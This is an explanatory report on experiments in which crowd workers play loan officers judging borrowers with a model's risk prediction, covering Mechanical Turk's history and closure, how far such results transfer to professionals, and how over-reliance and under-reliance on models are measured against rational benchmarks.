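# Crowd workers as stand-ins for loan officers in experiments on AI-assisted decisions

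## How crowd workers came to play loan officers

A crowd worker does paid tasks through an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific, usually without any training in the decision a researcher wants to study. A loan officer is a professional who approves, rejects or prices loans. In many experiments on AI-assisted decisions, crowd workers play the loan officer. They read about a borrower, see a machine prediction (a model's risk score or recommendation, shown to the person who makes the final decision), and then decide for themselves. Researchers use the results to discuss how lenders, courts and governments should use such models. How well the results apply to those settings depends on how closely a layperson at a home computer resembles a professional at work.

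### The marketplace

Amazon opened Mechanical Turk in 2005. It had first built the service to help label data on its own store, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026), and named it after an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a human chess master hidden inside. "Requesters" posted small jobs, called Human Intelligence Tasks, such as labelling images, transcribing audio or answering surveys. Many paid a few cents. Workers accepted a task and submitted their work, which the requester could reject without paying. Amazon's documentation put the workforce at more than 500,000 people in 190 countries, though nobody outside the company knows how many were active in recent years.

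Some crowd workers did these tasks for a living. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) recalls turning to the platform in 2015, when an illness made it necessary to work from home, and relying on it as a full-time job. A participant who decides on a fictional loan application may well have spent the previous hour tagging photographs.

Amazon explained to workers on its help pages that requesters could host tasks on their own servers. An academic therefore needed only to build an experiment as a web page, post a link to it and set a price. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* (Cohen, Lempert and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this arrangement from the older online panel. Crowd workers see a list of studies, with the length and cash payment of each, and choose the ones they want. A panel company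 approaches people who have already signed up with it and controls what they earn.

### Why researchers adopted it, and whom they let in

Early web experiments relied on unpaid volunteers recruited through emailed links, advertisements and busy websites. Researchers had little control over how many people turned up, so an experiment might have to stay open for a long time, according to *Presentation and response timing accuracy in Adobe Flash and HTML5/JavaScript Web experiments* (2014). Mechanical Turk removed most of the wait and was also cheap. For *Measuring the Prevalence of Problematic Respondent Behaviors* (2016), researchers paid 870 workers 75 cents each for a seven-and-a-half-minute survey, about $6 an hour. On a university campus, they offered roughly twice that rate and had 88 participants when the term ended.

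Psychologists soon checked whether the data were reliable. Crump, McDonnell and Gureckis (2013), in *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research*, reran classic laboratory experiments on the platform, including the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, and replicated a broad set of them. In those years, crowd workers were usually compared with students. *Upon Repeated Reflection* (2019) lists what won academics over: a pool larger and more varied than a typical university's, low pay and fast data collection. These advantages made Mechanical Turk a good replacement for undergraduate participants, but had no bearing on whether crowd workers could stand in for bankers.

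Crowd workers appealed to researchers studying machine predictions because they made large samples possible. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, recruited 2,685 workers in two weeks of May 2020 and kept the 2,140 who finished and passed their checks. Base pay was $3 per person, or $6,420 for those 2,140. Green and Chen also argue that trials with laypeople can test a model before an institution adopts it, whereas evidence on how professionals use it usually arrives after years of use, when its mistakes have already affected people.

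Screening mostly relied on the approval rate, the share of a worker's earlier tasks that requesters had accepted. Green and Chen asked for 75% and a location in the United States; many others asked for 95%. Cohen and colleagues point out that universities generally expect their researchers to pay everyone who completes a study, so careless workers, and even bots, can keep a high approval rate. *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data* (Shimoni and Axelrod, 2025) found 110 psychology papers from 2024 that had used the platform, two thirds of which had set no qualification. Shimoni and Axelrod then tested workers with questions such as "Calculate 17 − 12" and a statement that a person with a cancer diagnosis is likely to feel glad. In their pilot, the strictest set of checks removed 80 to 85% of ordinary workers, and requiring a 95% approval rate made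 little difference. Workers to whom Amazon had given its "Masters" badge for past performance almost never failed the checks. None of these filters selects for knowledge of lending, and screening for attention may change the make-up of the sample as well as its quality, since the Masters workers were about twelve years older on average.

### One trial, from profile to bonus

Green and Chen (2019) ran a typical lending experiment on Mechanical Turk for *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. They started with published records of loans that Lending Club, an online lender, issued in 2015. They kept the 206,913 loans that borrowers had either repaid in full or defaulted on, trained a model to predict default, and set aside 300 loans that the model had not seen in training. Just over a quarter of the 300 had ended in default.

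Participants read a tutorial and took a comprehension test; Green and Chen threw out the data of anyone who needed more than three attempts. Each remaining participant then judged 40 of the 300 loans. Each loan appeared as a short written profile with seven facts: the applicant's annual income, credit score and home ownership, and the loan's size, interest rate, repayment period and monthly instalment. Lending Club's records also included the applicant's job, but Green and Chen left it out because they showed participants only what the model had used.

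The experiment randomly assigned participants to six conditions. The one called Update tracked most closely how a participant's judgement changed. Participants first estimated the chance of default unaided, on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They then saw the model's estimate for the same loan and answered again. If the first answer was 20%, the model's estimate was 40% and the final answer was 30%, the participant had moved half the distance to the model's estimate. Researchers call this reliance, meaning how far a person's observed decisions follow the machine's prediction. In the other conditions, participants either saw no model estimate or saw it from the start. Some versions that showed it from the start also filled in the answer in advance, gave an explanation, or showed the true outcome after each reply.

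Since the loans were old, Green and Chen knew how each had turned out and could pay for accuracy. On top of a flat $2, an answer earned

payment in cents = 5 × [1 − (p − o)²]

where p is the estimated probability of default and o is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if the borrower repaid. An answer of 30% earns 4.55 cents on a loan that the borrower repaid and 2.55 cents on a default. The formula rewards honesty. For a participant who believes the true chance is q, the expected value of the bracket is 1 − q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p², and this is highest when p equals q.

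The payment scheme rewards effort less. Someone who answered 50% for every loan without reading anything would earn 3.75 cents per loan, or $1.50 of the possible $2. Predicting a 0% chance of default for a loan that went bad forfeits only five cents.

After exclusions, 732 people remained in the lending half of the study. On average, they rated their familiarity with financial lending between "slightly" and "moderately". They earned an average of about $17 an hour, which is good pay for the platform.

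In other trials, participants make a decision instead of estimating a probability. In Green and Chen's 2021 experiment, some participants approved or rejected 30 applications for government home-improvement loans after a tutorial on the considerations in such decisions. These loans are meant to support low-income applicants as well as to be repaid. These participants received the flat $3 and no bonus for accuracy. Sessions in the lending half lasted 19 minutes on average, including surveys and the tutorial, so at that pace participants would have spent less than 40 seconds on each application.

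### What the loan officer does

*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how banks in one country, Germany, decide on consumer loans of up to about one million euros. It draws on a roundtable of 13 experts and interviews with 19, about half of them employees of lenders.

A loan file starts with an application, online or at a branch. At a branch, a front-desk adviser talks to the applicant and helps enter the figures correctly, which matters because input errors often cause applications to fail. The bank rates the applicant on what it already knows, such as income, spending and the history of the account, and buys a credit score from an outside agency, in Germany usually Schufa. Software combines the bank's rating and the credit score into a recommendation. According to the interviewees, this software follows fixed rules that the bank's management has chosen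 and involves no machine learning, although some staff who use it every day call it AI.

The software gives its recommendation as a traffic light. Green means front-desk staff should generally approve the loan, and red means they should reject it. On yellow, the loan officer passes the file to a risk analyst, who weighs further criteria and can decide largely independently of the software. Staff may also overrule the light or work around the system by hand when a case does not fit its fields. One adviser described a customer who was living on a severance payment until a pension began ten months later, saying the system would treat this customer as having no income.

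Internal and external auditors, the German financial supervisor BaFin and the European Central Bank review the bank's procedures. Its lending must also comply with the law on consumer credit, data protection and discrimination. A loan officer's bonus or promotion may depend on the volume or performance of their loans, while a crowd worker who departs from the model's recommendation risks a few cents. Züger and colleagues note that bank staff who fear serious consequences from a single bad decision may be less willing to depart from the recommendation.

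In the German process, software almost entirely decides the clear approvals and rejections, even where an employee enters the final decision. Human review concentrates on yellow-light files, circumstances the form cannot record, and loans above a million euros. One researcher told Züger and colleagues that personal judgement counts for more in real-estate lending than in consumer credit. Their interviews show where people use judgement but do not measure how many loans depend on it. The European Court of Justice held in its Schufa ruling that a decision can count as solely automated even with a person in the process, if that person's decision "draws strongly" on the machine's output. Loan decisions may therefore count as solely automated where an employee approves every green light.

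This also limits how much of a loan officer's work a crowd experiment can imitate. Participants in Green and Chen's study judged a random sample of a lender's loans, most of them presumably routine, while a loan officer's discretion matters most on applications that software could not decide.

Green and Chen (2019) tested laypeople and warned against reading the results as a direct indication of what practitioners do. Loan officers differ from crowd workers in both training and circumstances, so a gap between their choices could come from years of reading credit files or from having to deal with applicants and auditors. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) tested professionals in circumstances closer to a crowd worker's. They gave 150 loan officers, underwriters and loan processors simplified versions of real applications, showed most of them some form of AI risk signal,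 and paid ten cents for each correct decision. The participants had professional experience, but they could not question applicants and would not have to answer for bad loans. Professionals are harder to recruit for such studies, and this sample was much smaller than Green and Chen's 2,140 laypeople.

### The end of Mechanical Turk

Amazon Mechanical Turk, the platform behind much of this research, no longer exists. Amazon stopped accepting new customers in July 2026 and announced on the Mechanical Turk homepage in late August that the service would close on 30 September. It wrote that it regularly evaluates its services and had decided to close this one "following an assessment". TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) reported that the company gave no specific reason. Krista Pawloski, a long-time worker and organiser, wrote in *What the End of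 Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race*, published by In These Times, that Amazon had been quietly divesting for years while competitors took its market.

The closure went ahead on the announced date. According to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026), requesters had until 30 October to approve work and award bonuses, and transaction histories remain available until 28 January 2027 for anyone who needs to document an old study.

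Researchers who want to know how people handle machine predictions about borrowers still have to work from these experiments. New studies can recruit from platforms with their own participant pools, such as Prolific and Connect, a newer platform from the recruitment company CloudResearch. Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, found that people on Prolific and CloudResearch were more likely than Mechanical Turk workers to pass attention checks, follow instructions and give meaningful answers. That should reduce the noise in a lending experiment, but participants would still lack lending experience.

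Workers on any such platform may now also use AI to answer, a problem that the early adopters did not face. The Next Web cites a 2023 study in which researchers in Switzerland estimated that as many as 46% of the platform's workers used AI models to help with their jobs. If a participant gives the borrower's profile to a chatbot before answering, the "unaided" first judgement is already a machine prediction, and the experimenter measures how far one model's output moves towards another's.

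## What it means for a sample to represent decision-makers

Critics of crowd experiments often call the samples unrepresentative, which can mean several things. Crowd workers may differ from the general public, or from loan officers, in age, income or schooling. They may also respond differently from loan officers to whatever the experiment tests, such as seeing a machine prediction. Only this difference in response matters for a claim about an experimental effect. A sample that resembles neither the public nor loan officers can still produce an accurate estimate of the effect on loan officers if its members respond as loan officers would.

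### Resemblance and response

Crowd workers differ considerably from the public in age and income. In *Testing the Waters*, Snowberg and Yariv (2021) gave the same paid survey of economic behaviour to university students, Mechanical Turk workers and a representative sample of Americans. According to their online appendix, 1% of the Mechanical Turk workers were 65 or older, against 13% of the representative sample, and 32% had incomes below $20,000, against 17%. A researcher could close these gaps with quotas for age and income, but a sample that matched the public would still contain almost no loan officers, because the public contains very few.

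A researcher could also use quotas to match the proportions of age, sex and education among crowd workers to those among bank staff. The sample would then resemble a lending department demographically, but the matching would not give its members any practice in reading credit files.

Many experiments on machine predictions randomly assign participants to see or not see a model's prediction, then compare how often each group's decisions match the model's recommendation. The result applies to loan officers if seeing the prediction changes their rate of agreement by the same amount, even if they start at a different rate. *Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk* (Coppock, 2018) makes this point about political surveys. Mechanical Turk workers hold more liberal opinions than the public, but an argument may still shift both groups by the same amount. In lending, suppose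 that unaided decisions match the model on 60% of loans for crowd workers and 75% for loan officers. If seeing the prediction adds ten percentage points in each group, the crowd experiment correctly estimates the effect for loan officers.

Different starting levels can still be a warning, because they limit how large an effect can be. If loan officers already agreed with the model on 95% of loans, seeing its predictions could raise agreement by at most five percentage points.

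### The reweighting formula

People rarely all respond alike. If researchers know which traits change the response, they can sort people into types, estimate the effect for each type, and average the results in the proportions of the group they care about, the target:

effect in the target group = sum over types of (effect for that type × that type's share of the target group)

In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) introduce the formula with the example of applying results from a medical trial in Los Angeles to New York, where people are older on average. They weight the effect for each age group in the trial by that group's share of New York's population. Demographers have used the same arithmetic for about a century.

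Now suppose that seeing a prediction raises agreement with the model by 20 points among younger participants and by 10 among older ones. In a crowd that is 60% young, the average effect is

(0.6 × 20) + (0.4 × 10) = 16 points.

If only 20% of loan officers are young, the estimate for the profession is

(0.2 × 20) + (0.8 × 10) = 12 points.

The researcher can correct the estimate from 16 to 12 without testing any loan officers. The calculation needs only the profession's age structure, which a bank's personnel records could supply. The correction makes the estimate somewhat less precise, because each younger participant counts as a third of a person and each older one as two. A crowd of 1,000 gives an estimate about as precise as one from 600 people recruited in the right proportions.

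Even with random assignment within the experiment, the answer of 12 is sure to be correct only if three conditions hold. First, the types must capture every trait that both changes the effect and is more common in one group than the other, so that a young loan officer responds as a young crowd worker does. Second, the task, the setting and the measured outcome must be the same. Third, every type in the target group must appear in the sample, a condition called overlap.

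Age is a risky way to define types here, because in a bank it partly stands for experience. An older loan officer has probably read thousands of credit files, while an older crowd worker may have read none. Pearl and Bareinboim analyse a similar case, in which researchers never recorded age and sort people by language proficiency, which tends to rise with age. If the relation between age and proficiency differs between Los Angeles and New York, people with the same proficiency in each city are of different ages and will respond differently. The right correction depends on why proficiency differs. The Los Angeles result needs no correction for New York if New Yorkers learn the language younger and the two cities have the same age structure, but it does need one if New Yorkers are older. Both explanations can fit the same data, which is why Pearl and Bareinboim call transportability, or whether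 an effect found in one population can be applied to another, "a causal, not statistical notion".

In the lending example, moving from 16 points to 12 could therefore be a mistake. The older crowd workers may have followed the model less because they were more wary of computers, and older loan officers, who use lending software every day, may not share that wariness.

Sorting people by how much they trusted the model, as reported in a questionnaire at the end, fails for another reason. Seeing the prediction may have changed their trust. Pearl and Bareinboim show that the simple formula uses the wrong weights when the treatment affects the trait used to sort people. The researcher would need to know how much loan officers trust the model after seeing its prediction, which a crowd experiment cannot measure.

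Pearl and Bareinboim also explain why published studies rarely state such assumptions. Researchers look careful when they list threats to a conclusion but invite attack when they state the assumptions that would justify it, so they prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Researchers who end a crowd study with a warning about its sample have declared a threat, but to support a claim about loan officers, they would also have to say which people they expect to respond alike, and why.

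### When nobody in the sample has the trait

Suppose the example also includes lending experience, which no crowd worker has, and that seeing the prediction *lowers* experienced loan officers' agreement with the model by 5 points, perhaps because it prompts them to look for what the model has missed. The 5-point drop is invented, but the crowd data could not rule it out. Reweighting by age gives plus 12 points whether the true effect among experienced officers is minus 5, plus 12 or plus 30, because the crowd sample includes no one with lending experience.

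If every loan officer in the target group is experienced, the estimate of plus 12 has the wrong sign. A mixed group is less extreme. Say that 70% of officers are experienced and that the other 30%, all new to the job, respond by 12 points on average. The true effect is then

(0.3 × 12) + (0.7 × −5) = 0.1 points,

or practically nothing.

The error equals the share of the target group that the experiment could not include, multiplied by the difference between the effect among those people and the effect among everyone else. Here it is 0.7 × 17, or 11.9 points. *Overlap Violations in External Validity* (Huang, 2024) develops this rule into a method for judging how fragile a result is. The rule can also be used to calculate how unusual the missing people would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Suppose agreement rose by 12 points among everyone else. If the missing people made up 10% of the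 target group, their agreement would have to fall by 108 points to cancel the average effect, which is impossible. The fall needed would be only 12 points if they made up half the group, and just over 5 if they made up 70%. Crowd studies of lending are fragile by this measure because people with lending experience make up most of the profession.

Measuring more traits does not help when some kinds of people are missing from the sample. Huang illustrates this with a programme in northern Uganda that gave groups of young adults cash grants, averaging about $7,500 per group, to start businesses or pay for training. People who received grants did 337 more hours of vocational training than people who did not. After Huang reweighted the sample to match the rest of northern Uganda in age, gender, education and household assets, the estimate fell to 207 hours, and its standard error rose from 16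 to 68. But everyone in the experiment had written an application and passed a screening. The wider population included people without the initiative or ability to apply, and Huang points out that they would still be missing from the sample even if the researchers had measured initiative perfectly. Loan officers have also been through a selection, first when a bank recruited them and then over years in the job.

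Some gaps are less serious. *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* (2026) distinguishes types of people a study could never include from types that had a small chance of inclusion and are rare or absent in the data by chance. Mechanical Turk workers over 65 were rare. Reweighting them to match the public is possible, but each would count for roughly thirteen people, so the estimates would be imprecise. A larger sample would help. Lending experience may also be rare rather than absent on a big platform, since some crowd workers must have once worked in a bank. A researcher could search for them, although people who left banking for paid online tasks may not respond like those who stayed. But even a very large crowd experiment would lack loan officers deciding real applications under their employer's supervision.

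When a type of decision-maker is missing from a sample for structural reasons, researchers can assume how that type would respond, or they can narrow their claims. A crowd experiment on loans most naturally represents laypeople who judge borrowers with a model's help, such as small investors choosing loans on a peer-to-peer lending site. Newly hired bank staff might be close to this group. Problems arise when researchers apply the result to experienced professionals.

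### Same people, different job

Even a sample made up entirely of loan officers might not show how loan officers behave at work. According to Coppock, the people, treatment, context and outcome measure must all match before a finding applies in another setting. In lending, the treatment is deciding with a prediction in view. Some crowd workers see a percentage beside seven facts about a stranger, forty times in one sitting. A German loan officer sees a traffic-light rating from software that the bank has used for years, and may have learned where it goes wrong. The context at the bank includes auditors, bonuses and colleagues.

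The outcome measure alone can make the participants' task different from a loan officer's. If a model estimates a 40% risk of default and a participant raises their own estimate from 20% to 30%, the participant has relied heavily on the model. But if the bank rejects only applicants above 35%, both of the participant's estimates lead to approval, and the model has not influenced the decision. Paying participants for accurate percentages shows how far their estimates move, but a bank also needs to know how often those changes would alter its lending decisions.

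Reweighting cannot correct for a difference in context, because everyone in an experiment usually works in the same one. If no participant answers to an auditor, the data cannot show how auditors affect decisions. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) shows how serious this problem is even with experiments in several places. The researchers try to predict the effect of microcredit, small loans to poor households, on household revenue in Bosnia from trials in six other countries. The countries differ in interest rates, loan sizes and how lenders promote the loans. Six countries allow only five independent comparisons, but the analysis includes nine terms describing the lending environment, so at least four combinations of those terms remain undetermined. Recruiting more households in each country would make the six existing estimates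 more precise but would not determine those combinations.

By the same reasoning, a hundred crowd experiments in which nobody faces an auditor or meets an applicant count as one setting with respect to those two features. Suppose a crowd experiment finds an effect of 12 points, and a bank whose officers face auditors and meet applicants finds an effect of 2, with people who would otherwise respond identically. The two features together reduce the effect by 10 points. At an online lender whose officers face auditors but never meet applicants, the effect would be 2 points if auditors account for the entire drop, and 12 if meeting applicants accounts for it. Auditors could even reduce the effect by 30 points while meetings increase it by 20, in which case the online lender's effect would be minus 18.

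Boyarsky and colleagues handle such gaps by setting a limit on the unknown influences and calculating the range of answers consistent with it. In this case, a researcher might argue that neither feature changes the effect by more than 8 points in either direction. It would follow that auditors reduce the effect by 2 to 8 points and that the effect at the online lender is between 4 and 10 points. This range assumes that the two influences are additive, and it is only as credible as the 8-point limit. But because the assumption is stated, other researchers can dispute it.

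### Direction is easier to carry over than size

The range from 4 to 10 settles the direction of the effect but not its size, which is often enough. A psychologist who wants to know whether people follow advice more readily when it comes with an explanation may need only the direction. A bank that wants to know how many loan decisions will change after it installs a model needs the size, and for that the experiment has to match the bank's own conditions much more closely.

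The age example also shows why the direction of an effect is easier to generalize than its size. If agreement rises by 20 points in one age group and by 10 in the other, the average rise in any mix of the two is between 10 and 20. The researcher can therefore conclude that the effect is positive in the profession without knowing its members' ages, provided that each age group responds as it did in the crowd. Researchers can strengthen this argument by varying the participants, the model and the outcome measure. If agreement rises in every version, and the target situation plausibly falls within the range they tested, the direction probably holds there too.

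An effect of minus 5 among experienced officers falls outside that range. The claim that crowd workers defer to a model while loan officers depart from it may be about the direction of the effect as well as its size. Agreement among many crowd experiments cannot show whether that claim is true unless the experiments include something close to a loan officer's experience and circumstances.

### How crowd workers compare with students and the public

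Researchers have compared crowd workers with other samples many times, mostly with encouraging results. Snowberg and Yariv found similar correlations between behaviours among students, crowd workers and a representative sample. Average behaviour differed, but the students' behaviour set bounds on what the other groups did. Both non-student samples gave noisier answers than the students. In additional laboratory experiments, Snowberg and Yariv found no evidence that observation changed how participants behaved, although an experimenter watching puts much less pressure on people than a bank's auditor does.

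Coppock compared treatment effects directly, rather than correlations between behaviours, by repeating 12 survey experiments on Mechanical Turk with almost identical questionnaires. Other researchers had first run the experiments on probability samples, mostly national. Most of the experiments tried to change people's views on policies such as gun control, immigration or free trade by giving them an argument or a piece of information. Across 40 pairs of effects, the correlation between the original samples and the crowd was 0.85. Of the 25 effects that were statistically significant in the original samples, 18 were also significant on Mechanical Turk, all in the same direction. Of the 15 that were not significant in the original samples, 11 were also not significant on Mechanical Turk.

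For three of the studies, Coppock also repeated the experiments on new national samples. Across ten effects, the original results had a correlation of 0.85 with the new national results and 0.90 with the Mechanical Turk results. With only ten effects, the small difference between these correlations means little, so the crowd samples reproduced the original results about as well as the new national samples did.

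Coppock also reports lower figures from other comparisons. Mullinix, Leeper, Druckman and Freese had earlier repeated 20 experiments and found a correlation of 0.75 between crowd and national results. Krupnikov and Levine chose treatments that they expected to affect some groups more than others, compared Mechanical Turk workers with a sample from the polling company YouGov, and found a correlation of 0.41.

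The reweighting formula explains the contrast. If a treatment affects everyone equally, the make-up of the sample has no influence on the average effect. Coppock thinks this is why the results of the policy experiments carried over so well to other samples, and tested whether the effects varied between people within each experiment. Most of the tests found no clear variation, but Coppock later reported in *Errata* that they had less power, meaning a lower chance of detecting real variation, than the published article claimed. With 500 people in each condition, the chance of detecting variation with a standard deviation of 0.2, measured against the usual spread of answers, was about 0.6, not the 0.8 given in the article. For variation half as large, it was about 0.15, not 0.6. The treatments moved opinions by only about 0.2 on the same scale, so the tests would usually have missed variation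 half the size of the average effect. The correction doesn't change the 0.85 correlation, but it weakens the support for Coppock's explanation of it.

Even a perfect correlation would be weak evidence about loan officers, because both samples in all these comparisons consisted almost entirely of laypeople. The comparisons show that laypeople on Mechanical Turk mostly respond like laypeople elsewhere. Coppock also kept the treatments, contexts and outcome measures the same to isolate differences between people, but moving from a crowd experiment to a bank changes all of them.

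Coppock fairly argues that critics cannot dismiss a crowd result just by listing ways in which crowd workers differ from the target group. They also need a reason to think the effect would differ. There is a good reason in the case of machine predictions about borrowers. People who know little about lending have little basis for questioning the model's estimate, and may be wise to follow it. Loan officers have their own judgement of the file, and sometimes know things about the applicant that the model does not. This makes lending more like the treatments Krupnikov and Levine chose than like an argument about free trade. It gives reason to expect a smaller effect among loan officers, but does not settle whether the effect would disappear or reverse.

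## Over-trust and how it is measured

A researcher who claims that crowd workers rely on a model too much, or that loan officers rely on it too little, needs to know how much reliance would be right. Studies often don't state that standard. They report how often people followed the model, or how often they followed it when it was wrong, and neither figure by itself shows that people trusted it too much.

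### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on something because one expects it to perform well, while reliance is behaviour. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish the two because people also rely on systems to save time, reduce their workload or avoid risk. A loan officer may think poorly of the bank's software and still approve every loan it recommends, because an auditor would question a decision to overrule it.

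Over-reliance means following a machine prediction that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting one that is right. Over-trust means giving a prediction more weight than its accuracy and the person's own information justify. Researchers often attribute over-reliance to automation bias, a tendency to defer to automated output instead of checking it. The opposite is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it is accurate. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey used the term in 2015 for people who avoided algorithms after seeing them make mistakes.

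The reason for an override cannot be known from the override alone. The German bank adviser whose customer was living on a severance payment had a good reason to doubt the software, but someone who dislikes computers might have overruled it too. The adviser's override would be a deliberate deviation, meaning a departure from the prediction for a reason the person could state, but a count of overrides would not distinguish it from one made out of dislike for computers.

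### Weight on advice

For before-and-after estimates, like those in Green and Chen's Update condition, researchers express reliance as a ratio:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (machine prediction − first estimate)

Suppose a participant first puts the chance of default at 40%, sees a prediction of 70% and settles on 61%. They have moved 21 of the 30 percentage points toward the prediction, so the weight is 21 ÷ 30, or 0.7. A weight of 0 means the participant ignored the prediction, and 1 means they adopted it.

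The ratio becomes erratic when the first estimate is already close to the prediction. For example, moving from 40% to 45% after a prediction of 42% gives a weight of 2.5. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) compares advice from AI systems and a human expert. In one analysis, it kept only answers where the first estimate and the advice were at least five units apart, and clipped every ratio to the range from 0 to 1. Its other method fits a single weight to all the answers, so an answer with a gap of 30 points counts 36 times as much as one with a gap of 5.

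Clipping extreme weights removes some careless answers, but it can also remove the behaviour that matters most in a study of loan officers. An officer who sees a prediction of 70%, looks at the file again and lowers their estimate from 40% to 35% has a weight of about −0.17. Clipping changes this to 0, the same weight as for an officer who never read the prediction.

People with very different habits can also have the same average weight. A mean of 0.7 could come from someone who moves 70% of the way toward the prediction on every loan, or from someone who adopts the prediction on seven loans out of ten and ignores it on the other three. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process), found very uneven responses among 377 Prolific participants who judged from photographs whether people were over 21. Participants left their estimate unchanged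 after an AI recommendation 78.6% of the time, yet only 8.5% never changed an answer.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

For yes-or-no decisions, researchers count errors instead. Suppose a model gives the right recommendation on 80 of 100 loans. A participant follows 72 of those 80 recommendations, and 14 of the 20 wrong ones. On the usual definitions, which Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Text to Trust*, also use, the two rates are:

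over-reliance = 14 ÷ 20 = 70%

under-reliance = 8 ÷ 80 = 10%

The participant is right on the 72 loans where they followed good advice and on the 6 where they rejected bad advice, for an accuracy of 78%, slightly below the model's 80%.

The participant in this example did worse than the model because they rejected eight good recommendations and only six bad ones. Following all 100 recommendations would have raised their over-reliance rate to 100%, but it would also have raised their accuracy to 80%. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out this contradiction in published work. When people do better with a model than alone but worse than the model by itself, they apparently should have followed it more, yet researchers using the usual definitions often blame over-reliance.

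The number of errors implied by an over-reliance rate also depends on the model's accuracy. Li and colleagues ran an experiment on Prolific with one model that predicted people's incomes and was right 76% of the time, and another that predicted reoffending and was right 62% of the time. An over-reliance rate of 70% would mean about 17 errors per 100 cases with the first model and about 27 with the second.

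A further problem is that people can agree with a model without relying on it. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, reliance cannot be inferred when a person's first decision already matches the advice. Suppose the participant had decided on each of the 100 loans before seeing the model's recommendation:

| First decision | Model's recommendation | Loans | Final decision matches the model |
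|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 59 | 59 |
| Wrong | Right | 21 | 13 |
| Right | Wrong | 9 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 11 | 11 |

The participant followed 14 wrong recommendations but would have made 11 of those mistakes anyway. On nine loans, the model was wrong and the participant would have been right without it, and they followed the model on only three of these.

In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that use only the middle rows. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first decisions that people correct after good advice, here 13 of 21, or 62%. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first decisions that they keep despite bad advice, here 6 of 9, or 67%.

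### How much weight is right

None of these measures shows whether a person trusted the model too much. That takes a benchmark. The simplest applies when the person and the model both make estimates that are right on average, their errors are independent, and there is no other information. If the final estimate puts weight w on the model, its error variance is

w² × (model's error variance) + (1 − w)² × (person's error variance)

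and this is smallest when

w = person's error variance ÷ (person's error variance + model's error variance).

*Forecast combinations* (2022) traces this way of choosing weights to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) derives the same weights from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence.

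A person whose error variance is four times the model's should put a weight of 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8, on the model's estimate. If the participant who moved from 40% to 61% had that error variance, they should have moved to 64%, so their weight of 0.7 was under-trust. If they were as accurate as the model, the right weight was 0.5 and the right answer 55%, so the same 0.7 was over-trust.

Neither mistake adds much error, and a person can over-trust a model and still benefit from it. If the model's error variance is 1, the less accurate person ends up with a variance of 0.85 when 0.80 was possible, and the more accurate person with 0.58 when 0.50 was possible. Both still do better than the model alone.

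Errors are rarely independent in lending, because the person and the model usually look at some of the same facts. The right weight then also depends on the covariance of their errors, C:

w = (person's variance − C) ÷ (person's variance + model's variance − 2C)

In Green and Chen's 2019 experiment, crowd workers saw only the facts that the model had used. If a worker's estimate is just the model's estimate plus some noise, C equals the model's variance and the right weight is 1, so moving only 70% of the way to the model's estimate is under-trust. If an officer has already made full use of all the model's information and also has soft information (knowledge about a borrower that is hard to record as data, such as an impression from an interview), C equals the officer's own variance and the right weight is 0. Most officers presumably fall somewhere between these extremes. The same shift toward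 the model can therefore be a mistake for an officer with private knowledge but sensible, or even too small, for a crowd worker with none.

People may also misjudge how much their information overlaps with the model's. Amin and colleagues analyse a person who treats the model's advice as independent when it partly repeats what they already know, and so counts the shared facts twice. A loan officer makes this mistake by treating a low credit score and the model's high estimate of risk as two separate warnings when the estimate is based largely on the score. When the overlap is moderate, a weak model can make such a person's decisions worse than they would be without a model.

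For yes-or-no decisions, Guo and colleagues look only at cases where a person's first decision differs from the model's. They compare the person with an imaginary rational decision-maker who has the same information and chooses between the two decisions. In the table, the participant and the model disagree on 30 loans, and the participant sided with the model on 16. The model is right on 21 of the 30, so if nothing in the files indicates which decision is right, a rational decision-maker would side with the model every time. By this standard, the participant under-relied on the model, despite having a 70% over-reliance rate.

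If the files do contain clues, people can lose accuracy by siding with the model too often or too rarely, or by siding with it about the right number of times but on the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an online experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Participants followed the AI more often than the rational benchmark, but this reduced their accuracy very little. Most of their lost accuracy came from following it on the wrong questions, so telling them to trust the AI less would hardly have helped.

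A fair benchmark must also use only what people could have known when they decided. A loan officer who approves a borrower on a recommendation that was 90% likely to be right has made a reasonable choice, even if the borrower defaults and a researcher counts the decision as over-reliance. The benchmark must account for costs as well. If a default costs the bank ten times what a repaid loan earns, the officer should approve only when the chance of repayment is above 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%. Rejecting an applicant with an 85% chance is then correct, although researchers would usually count it as under-reliance if the model recommended approval and the borrower would have repaid.

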